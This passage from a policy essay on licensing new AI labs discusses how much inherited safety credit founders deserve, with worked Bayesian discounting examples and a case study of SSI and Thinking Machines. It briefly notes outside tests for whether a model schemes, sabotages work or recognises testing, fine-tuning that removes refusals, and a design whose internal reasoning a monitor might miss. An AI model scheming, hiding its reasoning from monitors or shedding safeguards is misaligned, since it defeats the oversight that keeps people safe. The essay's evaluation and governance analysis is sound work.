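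The source lab made 40 releases and skipped the test in four. If p is the chance of skipping it, the probability of that record is proportional to p^4 × (1 − p)^36. The power prior raises this expression to the power of the discount factor. At a factor of 0.1 it becomes p^0.4 × (1 − p)^3.6, the same expression that 0.4 skipped tests and 3.6 completed ones would give. The examiner adds these to the starting counts to get Beta(2.4, 5.6), so the expected skip rate is 2.4/8, or 30%. At a factor of 1, the examiner adds all 40 releases, and the expected skip rate is 6/44, or about 14%.

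The applicant then gets its licence and skips the test in three of its first six releases. These are its own releases, so they count in full, and the examiner adds three to each parameter.

| Discount factor | Source lab releases counted | Expected rate before the applicant's first release | Expected rate after it skips 3 of 6 | Weight on its own record (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 50% | 5/10 = 50% | 60% |
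| 0.1 | 4 | 2.4/8 = 30% | 5.4/14 ≈ 39% | 43% |
| 1 | 40 | 6/44 ≈ 14% | 9/50 = 18% | 12% |

The last column comes from the insurers' formula, which gives exactly the same estimates. K, the number of releases the examiner counts before the applicant has made any, is 4, 8 or 44. With full credit, Z = 6/(6 + 44), or 12%, so the source lab's record and the starting assumption make up the other 88%.

Full credit therefore hides the applicant's poor record. A lab that was like the source lab, and skipped the test 10% of the time, would have only about a 1.6% chance of skipping it at least three times in six releases. The applicant is probably a different kind of lab, but the full-credit estimate has risen by only four percentage points. If the applicant kept skipping half its tests, that estimate would take 36 releases to reach 30%, which is where the estimate at a factor of 0.1 started.

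The same calculation applies to a bad record. If the source lab had skipped the test in 30 of its 40 releases, a factor of 0.1 would raise the new lab's expected rate of skipping it from 50% to 62.5%.

### Choosing the discount factor

Estimating the factor from the data doesn't work well. Ibrahim and three colleagues proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) that as data accumulate, the estimated factor falls to zero if there is any difference between the old and new data. Even when the two match perfectly, it doesn't settle at 1. Pawel, Aust and Held reached a similar conclusion in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022). A new lab also has no data from which to estimate the factor.

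*The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) offers a formal way to find a guide value by linking the factor to hierarchical models, which treat several studies as related but not identical. To use this method, an AI licensing body would probably need records from many spin-offs and their source labs, and too few exist.

The examiner therefore has to use judgment based on four findings from the earlier steps. One simple method is to score each finding from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. The scores here are also invented.

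| Finding | What the examiner asks | Answer in the example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | What share of the people who ran the test at the source lab moved together? | Four of ten | 0.4 |
| Work | How similar are the models and the test? | Same test, but the new models act more independently | 0.7 |
| Time | How long ago did they last do this work? | One year, with the score halving every year | 0.5 |
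| Authority | Could they make sure the test happened? | They could delay a release, but the chief executive could overrule them | 0.7 |

The product is 0.098. Averaging the scores would give 0.575, which seems far too high for a team that left six of its ten members behind. Averaging would also let a high score make up for a zero, but a team that had no say in whether the test took place deserves no credit for the source lab's record, however recently it worked there. Multiplying is biased too, because each added question can only lower the result, so the licensing body should fix its list of questions before it sees any applicants.

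The team score matters because star stock analysts kept up their performance better when colleagues moved with them. Insurers use a simple cutoff instead. Ohio lets employers form groups that insurers rate together, and the Ohio Administrative Code's *Rule 4123-17-66* treats a group as continuing if more than half of the previous year's members remain. A sliding score is fairer than a cutoff, since little changes when a team goes from 49% to 51%. The sliding score also prevents double counting. If the ten testers split up among three new labs, the labs' team scores can't add up to more than 1.

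Similarity is harder to score because an examiner first has to decide which similarities matter. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a case in which FDA reviewers considered using adult trials to inform the analysis of two diabetes drugs in children. The disease progresses differently in children, but the reviewers concluded that borrowing the adult data was justified because the underlying biology is similar. An AI examiner should likewise look for the causes of a lab's record. If the source lab rarely skipped tests because its software blocked any untested release, its record would be weak evidence about a new lab without that software, even if both labs made the same kind of model.

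The time score should reflect how old the record is when the lab applies. The examiner doesn't need to keep lowering the factor as the lab makes its own releases, because those releases already dilute the inherited record. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (Reznik, 2026) shows that reducing the factor as new data arrive can't improve on the best constant factor.

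When founders come from several labs, each lab's record needs its own factor. Ibrahim and Chen allowed for separate factors in 2000, and *From priors to performance* (2026) also gives each historical data set its own. Suppose some of the applicant's staff came from a second lab, which skipped the test in 10 of 20 releases, and the examiner gives that lab's record a factor of 0.05. The examiner would add half a skipped test and half a completed one, and the applicant's expected rate would rise from 30% to about 32%.

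Reznik also provides a formula that can check whether a factor is reasonable. For a single rate, the best factor is

a = 1/(2ND + 1)

where N is the number of releases in the old record and D measures how different the two labs really are. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.) The formula is exact only under certain conditions, so it is a rough guide for a case this small. For a source lab that skipped 10% of tests over 40 releases, it gives these results:

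| Applicant's true rate of skipping | D | Best factor | Source lab releases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 0.53 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.037 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 30% | 0.116 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.368 | 0.03 | 1 |

The examiner doesn't know the applicant's true rate, but the table shows what each factor assumes. A factor of 0.1 is right if the applicant will skip about 30% of its tests. An examiner who proposes 0.5 is assuming that the new lab will be almost as reliable as the old one, and should have to defend that assumption.

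The formula also limits how much a long record can be worth. If the applicant's true rate is 30%, the source lab's record is never worth more than 1/(2D), or about 4.3 releases, even if it contains thousands. A fixed factor of 0.1 would count 400 releases as 40, which is far too many. A licensing body should therefore cap the number of releases an applicant can inherit, so that founders from the largest labs don't get more credit just because those labs release more often.

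### Whether the number is too precise to trust

Many people will object that these numbers are guesses presented as measurements. Nobody knows whether a year away from the work should halve a score, and an official who writes "0.098" may start to treat it as a measurement. Medical statisticians have the same difficulty with much better data. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* calls the choice of weight the major criticism of the power prior.

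The usual reply is that an examiner who is "reassured by the team's background" and approves the lab has still given that background some weight, but nobody else can tell how much. Two examiners could use the same phrase while applying weights that differ by a factor of ten. If they have to write down 0.05 and 0.5, a supervisor can see the disagreement and ask about it, and a rejected applicant can appeal against a specific number.

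Mahler and Dean acknowledge that one common version of credibility theory involves "somewhat arbitrary judgments" but say it has been very useful in insurance for decades. That success is weaker evidence that it would work for AI labs, because insurers cover thousands of similar firms and soon find out if their forecasts are wrong. A licensing body might see only three new labs a year, so its wrong guesses could go uncorrected for a long time.

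The reply therefore justifies writing the weight down, but not trusting it to two decimal places. The examiner doesn't need that much precision. By Reznik's calculation, a factor twice as high as the best one loses little predictive accuracy, and an estimate of D within an order of magnitude is enough. Large errors do matter. By the same formula, a factor ten times too high loses nearly five times as much accuracy as one ten times too low, so an examiner who is unsure should choose the lower figure.

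The examiner can also work out what factor would change the decision. If the licensing body accepts an expected rate of skipped tests of no more than 20%, an applicant that hasn't released anything meets that limit only if the factor is at least 0.3. The examiner doesn't have to choose between 0.08 and 0.12, because the applicant fails at both. If the applicant then skips three of its first six tests, the factor would have to be at least 0.75, which hardly anyone could defend for a lab that took four of ten testers. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* does something similar, repeating its analysis with the historical data at full weight, at half weight and with a third prior.

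A report should also give the uncertainty in its estimate. The estimate of 39% in the worked example has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 26% or 51%.

Even if the factor is right, the calculation treats all skipped tests alike, although skipping a biological weapons test on a powerful new model is much worse than skipping it on a minor update. A lab could also improve its rate by splitting one release into ten small ones and testing them all, so the licensing body would have to define a release in advance. And the method can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because even a long record without one provides little evidence of how likely one is.

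### Letting credit shorten an inquiry but never satisfy a requirement

A licensing body could avoid most of this arithmetic by ruling that inherited credit can shorten the examiner's inquiry but can never satisfy a requirement. If the rules required a lab to show that it can stop a release, every lab would have to do so, no matter who founded it. For a lab with a strong inherited record, the examiner might watch fewer drills or ask for fewer documents.

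Medicine regulators sometimes go further and let borrowed data support an approval. The FDA's guidance describes Rebyota, a treatment approved in 2022 that prevents a bowel infection from coming back. The main analysis of its final trial formally included data from an earlier trial. But both trials tested the same product, and the company still had to run the final one. A founder's record comes from a different organisation and would replace evidence that the new lab could supply about itself.

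The simple rule is clearly better when the examiner is wrong about the founders. If credit counts towards a requirement, a lab might get a licence without ever having shown that it can do something essential, whereas the simple rule makes the lab show this at least once. The rule is also fairer to people from outside the leading labs, who would face a longer examination but not a higher standard.

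A shorter inquiry still carries some risk. Suppose a lab's release process has a serious flaw, and each drill has an independent 50% chance of exposing it. Three drills would miss the flaw 12.5% of the time, two would miss it 25% of the time, and one would miss it half the time. An examiner who cuts three drills to one because the founders are impressive is giving weight to their record, possibly without realising how much, and makes the flaw four times as likely to escape notice.

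The best arrangement is probably to use the simple rule for the licence and the discount factor for planning the examination. The factor would help the examiner decide where to look first and how much to check, and the licensing body would set a minimum that no credit could reduce. For example, a lab with no inherited credit might have to pass three drills, and one with the strongest possible record might have to pass two.

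## Applying the steps to Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Former OpenAI leaders founded both Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Thinking Machines. At first, an examiner would have had much the same evidence about each, since the founders had impressive careers but neither lab had released a model. Thinking Machines has since released several models and explained how it tested some of them, while SSI has said almost nothing publicly. Much of what is said about SSI comes from its investors or unnamed sources, so an examiner would have to separate facts from reports.

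### What SSI's founders promised

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy announced SSI in a short statement on 19 June 2024. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. They planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and said their business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure.

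SSI's founders didn't explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if it fell behind, so nobody could show that SSI had broken this promise. The established labs' pledges to pause at least referred to thresholds, so outsiders noticed when the labs weakened them.

The original plan was also awkward for licensing. SSI intended to build superintelligence before selling anything, so outsiders would first have seen the lab handle a release when its model was most dangerous. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. A licensing body should welcome the change, because it could watch SSI release weaker models first.

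### Sutskever's record at OpenAI

Sutskever's best claim to safety credit is the Superalignment team, which he led with Jan Leike. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

The team's best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared that December. To simulate humans supervising an AI smarter than themselves, the researchers trained GPT-4 on the answers, including the mistakes, of a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model. With an extra technique, it typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, still below its full ability. Sutskever was one of 12 authors. The paper is good evidence that he understands a central problem in alignment, but it has little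 to do with testing a model before release.

The record on computing power is less clear. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received its 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, writing that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, about ten months after announcing it.

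The promise had no public schedule. If OpenAI had spread the promised computing power evenly over four years, the team would have received about a fifth of it in the first ten months, or roughly 4 percent of what the company had secured. But OpenAI may have meant to deliver most of it later. The company's allocation logs would show how much the team asked for and how much it got.

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and, until November 2023, a director, so he had more influence than most over whether the company kept the promise, but he didn't control the budget alone. He is chief executive of SSI. An examiner can ask what share of SSI's computing power has gone to safety work since 2024. A figure well below 20 percent would need a good explanation.

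On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Three days later, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part. He also signed a letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned that week.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) presents the vote to remove Altman as a dispute over ideology, in which Sutskever wanted to limit OpenAI's models to keep them safe. Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI puts more emphasis on Altman's conduct. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. The two accounts are compatible, since directors who can't trust a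 chief executive can't rely on what he tells them about safety either. But there is no public evidence that the vote was about a particular dangerous model, so an examiner shouldn't count it as a decision to stop one.

The vote shows that Sutskever was willing to act against a powerful colleague, but he reversed himself within three days, when the company seemed about to collapse. Although that may have been sensible, a licensing body would still want to know what he would do if stopping a model threatened to destroy SSI.

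### Two years of near silence

Gross was SSI's first chief executive. He left on 29 June 2025 to join Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever took over with Levy as president. Gross was known as an investor and former Apple manager, not for testing models, so his departure barely reduced SSI's inherited credit for safety. At OpenAI, Levy had led work on optimisation, which is mainly about training models well. Nearly all of SSI's inherited safety credit therefore depends on Sutskever, unless its lesser-known staff include people who tested models elsewhere.

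In August 2026 Globes reported that SSI had raised $7 billion, including about $5 billion from Nvidia, and employed more than 50 people in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, says SSI raised $2 billion in 2025. Adding its first $1 billion and Nvidia's money gives a total of about $8 billion, so these figures must be approximate. If the staff is close to 50, even the lower total is well over $100 million per employee, so a lack of money would not excuse SSI from running safety tests.

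The same month, two investors raised expectations of a first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides had invested in SSI, said the company planned to release one in August. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI backer, said he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it, and others guessed it was SSI's. No release appears to have followed by early December. Both men's firms benefit from high expectations of SSI, so an examiner should treat their remarks as advertising.

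机器之心 also reported that SSI had published no research in its first two years and that, for a long time, its website had little more than a short mission statement and job advertisements. SSI doesn't appear to have made any safety framework, test result or governance document public. It isn't necessarily breaking any rule, because California's SB 53 requires very little of a lab that has no revenue and hasn't deployed a model.

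Globes describes speculation that SSI's model can update its own weights, the numbers that determine its responses, while it reads new material. Most models keep the same weights after training, so a tester and a customer use the same model. If the speculation is true, it matters a great deal to an examiner, because a model that keeps learning could pass its tests and behave differently days later. Some of the experts Globes cites expect such a model to be safer, but SSI has published nothing that would let anyone check.

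There is slightly more evidence about security. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that interviewees at SSI had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. This suggests SSI takes secrecy seriously. Protecting a model from theft is part of safety capability, but a lab that guards its secrets well may still test its models poorly.

### The founders of Thinking Machines

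Mira Murati joined OpenAI in 2018 and became its chief technology officer in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT. She left in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines in February 2025.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Mira Murati had repeatedly delayed product launches, including search and voice features, because she thought they weren't ready. This is the kind of evidence an examiner should look for, because she apparently had the authority to go ahead and chose not to. The article doesn't make clear whether she thought the products were dangerous or just slow and full of bugs, but memos from the time might.

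The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 reflects less well on OpenAI. The *Washington Post* reported that the company squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it hadn't cut corners. Murati presented the model to the public. It isn't publicly known whether she set the schedule, fought it or merely accepted it, and an examiner shouldn't credit or blame her until it is.

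A smaller episode may be more revealing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Altman had told Murati that, according to OpenAI's legal department, GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the joint safety board with Microsoft. She asked the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. If documents confirm this, Murati checked a convenient claim that many executives would have accepted. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from her, so both founders might cite the same evidence in their applications. The licensing body could detect the overlap by keeping a register of credited events.

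Murati had five well-known co-founders, all of whom had worked at OpenAI. Lilian Weng had the most relevant experience, because she had built OpenAI's safety systems team, which had more than 80 people when she left in November 2024. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led its alignment research for a few months and then spent about half a year at Anthropic. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch were known mainly for training models. Zoph's work also involved safety, because he led post-training, the stage in which a model learns which requests to refuse.

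Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in October 2025. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that Zoph and Metz were returning. Thinking Machines and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure. A formal reference with a right of reply could help settle the dispute.

At least three of the six founders had left before Thinking Machines released its first model. Those three took with them more experience of training than of safety testing, so their departures weaken the case for inherited safety credit less than one would expect from losing half the founders. An examiner should confirm that Weng still works there and has a say in releases. If she doesn't, the lab has also lost most of the founding team's experience of release testing.

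### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch, on 15 July 2026. It published the weights, so anyone can download and change the model. In its announcement, the lab acknowledged that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available". A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published the next day, describes how the lab tested both models.

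In its own tests, the lab measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also tested them with direct requests for harmful content and with tasks in which they could operate software tools. The lab paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

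Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the lab's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people with eating disorders or at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get dangerous information about weapons and hacking from it. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage work or recognise that it was being tested.

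Thinking Machines also ran a study to find out the worst that Inkling could do after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data and can remove its refusals. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also mentions versions with their refusals suppressed, which testers used to estimate what the model could do for someone making weapons or planning a cyberattack.

These were sensible choices for an open model. Testing only the ordinary version would have shown how Inkling behaves with its safeguards in place, but a criminal has no reason to leave them there. The choice of outside testers also suggests that someone at the lab knew which dangers needed specialists.

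Inkling's model card gives no figures for the tests on weapons, hacking or loss of control, only the lab's conclusion that the model added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Inkling* (2026), found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. The lab could still show an examiner the missing figures in confidence.

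Thinking Machines published figures for refusals, although these figures matter less for a model whose refusals anyone can remove. FORTRESS is a benchmark of requests about weapons and violence that also includes harmless requests to detect models that refuse too much.

| Model | Weights | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |
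| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 86.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% |

At Inkling's launch, Thinking Machines described its built-in safeguards as the strongest of any open model in the comparison. That was true, but Inkling led Nemotron 3 Ultra by only 0.4 points. The comparison didn't include MiniMax M2.7, which appeared two weeks later in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). There it beat Inkling by more than eight points on harmful requests, though it did worse on harmless ones. There is no sign that the lab left MiniMax out deliberately, but an examiner should still choose the comparison models, or at least ask who did.

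The lab also gave its fullest explanation 16 days after it released Inkling's weights, when it could no longer recall them. The model card released with Inkling mentions most of the same tests, so they were probably finished before the release. Dated reports from the four testers would confirm this.

### The argument for releasing the weights

Thinking Machines argues that open models let people inspect and correct the assumptions that developers build into them, and keep expertise from concentrating in a few labs. The lab accepts that criminals can also use such models and that a release is irreversible, so it proposes to widen access in stages. Customers would first use a model on the lab's servers, then fine-tune it there through its Tinker service, and get the weights only if the evidence supported releasing them. Until then, the lab could monitor use and withdraw access.

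For Inkling, the main question was whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a reasonable question about a model that trails its rivals, because withholding Inkling protects very little if someone can already download a better model from another company.

But the standard can loosen over time, because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Suppose labs accept any model that is at most 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous open model available. After ten such releases, the most dangerous open model could be 63 percent more dangerous than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Thinking Machines says that passing this comparison isn't enough, and that it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or how easily it can be customised, would make harm easier, but it didn't publish an absolute limit.

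In the July post, Thinking Machines called its approach "not a complete release standard" and promised a more detailed framework, including conditions for stopping. In November the lab still cited the July post as its approach, so it probably had not yet published the detailed framework.

### The second generation of models

The lab's next model made the missing limit more important. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the new model, released on 5 November, scored 31 on its index of general ability, 18 points above Inkling-Small. On AutomationBench, which tests how well a model carries out tasks by itself, the score rose from 5 to 46 percent. If the lab published the weights as planned, this would be the highest-scoring open model from outside China.

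The July safety results can't be carried over to a model this much better. The argument from existing open models also gets weaker as a lab's models approach the best of them, since a criminal would have fewer equally good alternatives.

Thinking Machines seems to have recognised some of this. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said the lab would keep the weights closed at first and release them the following week, after outside testers had finished. In July, Willison noted that the lab was also holding back Inkling-Small's weights until testing was complete. These two delays are modest evidence of a routine.

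The lab named the release week before it had the results, though, which suggests that it expected the model to pass. An examiner should ask what result would have changed the date. Customers could also use and fine-tune the model on Tinker before the outside tests were complete. Even earlier, the lab had put unfinished versions on OpenCode, a coding tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha. This was much less risky than publishing weights because the lab could withdraw those versions, but the examiner should find out which safety tests Fledge-Alpha had passed before the public used it.

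On 20 November the lab released another open model, which runs its middle layers three times for each piece of text it produces. More of its reasoning may therefore happen internally, where a monitor that reads only the written reasoning would miss it. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) includes a study of whether people can still monitor such a model. The study is perhaps the best sign of independent judgement at the lab, because the possible danger comes from the lab's own design and its staff probably couldn't just copy a procedure from OpenAI.

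These releases suggest that Thinking Machines can test a model, but they don't show that it would act on a bad result. There is no public case of its tests leading it to cancel a release, and a careless lab might also have released Inkling, since the model was well behind the best ones.

### The parts of safety capability at each lab

An examiner can now fill in the table of capability parts for both companies. A part is "shown" if the lab's own conduct provides some evidence of it, "plausible" if the founders' careers do, and "unknown" if neither does.

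| Part of safety capability | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge and judgement | Plausible, from Sutskever's alignment research | Shown in part, by its choice of tests and its monitoring study |
| Routines | Unknown | Shown in part, by similar tests for two models and by twice holding back weights |
| Test tools and internal data | Unknown | Shown in part; it has its own test suite, but nobody outside has shown that it catches dangerous models |
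| Authority to stop a release | Unknown; Sutskever presumably has it, but perhaps nobody can overrule him | Unknown; Murati presumably has it |
| Money and computing power | Shown for the company, unknown for its safety staff | Shown in part; it paid for outside tests, but the safety team's share is unknown |
| Culture | Unknown | Unknown |

Press reports in 2025 said that Murati's vote on her company's board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If so, she can block a release or push one through even if every other director disagrees. The model cards for Inkling and Inkling-Small don't name the person who approved either release.

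In June 2026 the Thinking Machines column would have looked much like SSI's. Weng's experience would have made knowledge of release testing more plausible at Thinking Machines, but an examiner would still have had to guess about its routines and tools. Inkling's release provided evidence on both. It also gave the examiner four organisations to contact about the lab. Murati's six years at OpenAI could not provide such contacts, because Thinking Machines did not exist then.

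### Comparison with METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a model policy for developers whose systems are still well behind the best. This makes it a useful answer if SSI objects that it is unfair to expect a large company's paperwork from a lab with no product.

A developer using the template runs cheap tests to check that its models score below set limits on general ability and below separate limits on abilities related to weapons, hacking and AI research. It also checks that the models have had no special training on chemical or biological data. If a model fails any of these checks, stricter rules apply at once, including more thorough tests, better security and a duty to halt development if the safeguards aren't ready. Until then, the developer forecasts when its models will reach the limits and consults an outside auditor every three to six months.

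| What the template asks for | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on ability, set in advance | None public | None public |
| Tests during development and before release | Unknown | Yes, before release; less clear during development |
| A named person or team in charge | None public | None public |
| Outside checks | None public | Outside tests of models, but no public audit of the company |
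| A way for staff to report breaches, anonymously if they wish | None public | None public |
| A rule for halting development | None public | None public; the lab has promised stop conditions |

The template doesn't require a developer to have released anything. SSI could have named someone responsible, chosen an auditor and set up a reporting channel in its first month, and it may have done so privately. A lab with billions of dollars can easily afford these steps, so an examiner should expect to see the documents immediately. If SSI had to write them after the request arrived, that would also be evidence about its safety capability.

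Thinking Machines probably no longer counts as a developer behind the frontier in the template's sense. METR left the limits blank but suggested setting them below the best models of early 2024. One of its example tests is SimpleQA, which measures factual knowledge. The highest score METR lists for comparison is 42.6 percent, by OpenAI's o1. Inkling scored 43.9 percent on a revised version of that test. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but a model has to stay below every limit, and Inkling would almost certainly exceed at least one.

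If a licensing body updated the comparison to late 2026, Inkling would fall behind the frontier again. Updating it would be a mistake for dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a better model appears. The limits should rise only if there is evidence that models above the old limits are safe. By that standard, Thinking Machines should already be following the stricter rules, including a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own policy.

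No one can determine SSI's position without testing its model. If the lab has built the most important model of the year, as the rumours suggest, SSI passed the template's limits long ago. The template would also need changing for a model that keeps learning. It requires a new assessment when a developer uses four times as much effective computing power, and at least every six months, but a model that updates its own weights could change substantially between assessments.

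### What to credit and what to ask for

On the public evidence, SSI deserves some inherited credit for technical knowledge and almost none for anything else. An examiner might spend less time asking whether Sutskever understands how a powerful AI could deceive its supervisors. For OpenAI's record of testing models before release, the discount factor should be close to zero, because nobody has shown that the people who ran those tests moved to SSI. The next documents to request are:

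- computing logs since June 2024, showing how much SSI used for safety research and for testing
- every dangerous-capability test of its strongest internal model, including failed and abandoned tests
- the company's charter and shareholder agreements, to find out who can stop a training run and who can overrule Sutskever
- a staff list that identifies anyone who has tested a frontier model before release
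- the plan for its first release, with a procedure for retesting the model if its weights can change during use

Thinking Machines deserves credit mainly for its own work. It can plan a reasonable set of tests, hire outside specialists and hold back weights while they finish. The founders' records add a little, particularly Weng's if she is still involved. The examiner should ask this lab for:

- the four testers' full reports, sent directly by the testers, with their contracts and dates
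- the results of the fine-tuning study and of every test on versions with refusals suppressed
- minutes of the decisions to release Inkling and Inkling 2 Small, including any objections
- the tests that Fledge-Alpha passed before people outside the company used it
- the current draft of the promised stop conditions, and the name of the person who can apply them without Murati's agreement

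## When inherited credit should be withdrawn

Almost all the credit an examiner could give Safe Superintelligence depends on Ilya Sutskever. If he left, the company would still have its money and chips, but most of the reason for the credit would be gone. A licensing body should therefore record which people, owners and kinds of work each credit depends on, and require the lab to report any change in them.

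A lab that loses inherited credit need not lose its licence. If the credit only shortens the examination, the lab has to complete the part it skipped. A lab that had to pass only two drills instead of three because of its head of testing would have to pass the third once that person left. If it failed, the licensing body could move it to a staged or probationary licence. Because the consequences are limited, the lab has little reason to hide a resignation.

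### Events that should reopen the judgement

US regulations already list such events for airlines. The eCFR's *Data to Support Fitness Determinations* defines a "substantial change" to include a new kind of operation, such as moving from cargo to passengers or from short flights to long ones. It also covers a bankruptcy petition, a shareholder reaching 10 percent of the voting stock, a new chief executive, and the replacement of at least half the other key personnel. If the change substantially alters the basis of the airline's last fitness finding, the airline must file new evidence, even if it isn't asking for new authority.

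A list for AI labs could look like this:

| Event | Example | Effect on the credit |
|---|---|---|
| A key person leaves | The head of testing resigns | Credit based on that person ends |
| A key person loses authority | The chief executive can now overrule the release inspector | Credit for the power to stop a release ends; credit for knowledge stays |
| Control changes | A new investor gains the power to appoint most of the board | The examiner suspends the credit until the new owner has passed an assessment |
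| The lab outgrows its founding group | Staff double | The examiner recounts who does the safety work |
| The work moves to new dangers | The lab builds its first model that acts on the internet by itself | The credit doesn't cover the new danger |
| The earlier record changes | The source lab discovers an accident from the founder's time there | The examiner recalculates the credit |

Reopening the judgement won't always change it. Safe Superintelligence got a new chief executive in 2025, which would have triggered the airline rule, but the company lost hardly any safety experience when Daniel Gross left.

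A lab's move into new kinds of danger is the easiest change to miss, because its models can become more capable without anyone deciding to enter a new line of work. The licensing body should name the important steps in advance, such as publishing a model's weights for the first time.

### Reporting a vacancy

Under section 119.65 in the eCFR, an airline must tell the FAA within 10 days if one of its five required managers changes or a post falls vacant. The rule sets no limit on how long the post may stay empty. *Management Vacancies Under Sections 119.65 and 119.69* (2012), a now-expired FAA notice, suggested that 10 to 60 days was reasonable, based on airlines' existing practice. An airline could promote a qualified employee or ask for one of the FAA's usual exceptions.

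Ten days is too long for an AI lab to wait before reporting a key departure if it can keep releasing models in the meantime. Suppose the head of testing resigns on 1 June, the lab releases a model on 8 June, and it reports the vacancy on 11 June. The lab has complied with a 10-day rule, but nobody the examiner had approved was in charge of testing when the model was released. A 60-day limit would be worse, since Thinking Machines launched two models 15 days apart in July 2026. An AI lab should report the vacancy within a day or two and make no major release until an approved deputy takes over. This would be only a small burden if the lab names the deputy in advance.

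A loss of authority is harder to detect than a departure. An airline's manual has to state the duties and authority of each required manager. An AI lab could keep a similar document covering everyone whose record earned the lab credit, and report any changes to it. But a chief executive can sideline someone without changing that document, so the examiner should also ask these people in private, perhaps twice a year, which release they last delayed and whether anyone overruled them.

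### Approval before control changes

Britain requires approval before control of a bank changes hands. According to the Bank of England's *Change in control*, acquiring control without approval is a criminal offence, and even inserting a new holding company under the same ultimate owner requires approval. Under *Part XII Control Over Authorised Persons* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, control begins at 10 percent of the shares or votes, or at a smaller holding that brings significant influence, and the buyer needs approval again at 20, 30 and 50 percent. People who act together must add up their holdings.

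The British regulator has 60 working days to decide whether to approve a bank's purchase, and can pause that period once to ask for information. Among other things, it considers the reputation, knowledge, skills and experience of anyone who will direct the bank as a result of the purchase. An AI examiner would want to know the same about a lab's new owners.

Approval in advance matters even more for AI. A court can order someone to sell a bank's shares, but an owner who has copied a model's weights can keep the copy. It would be dangerous, though, to borrow the British rule that generally treats a purchase as approved if the regulator misses its deadline. An AI licensing body with few experts might miss deadlines because it was busy, so a missed deadline should leave the purchase on hold.

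Waiting could ruin a lab that is about to run out of money. British law requires the regulator to act faster when the Bank of England is dealing with a failing bank, and an AI law could include a similar rule for failing labs. Such a lab may be cutting its safety staff, so a quick decision would also benefit the public.

### Dilution by growth

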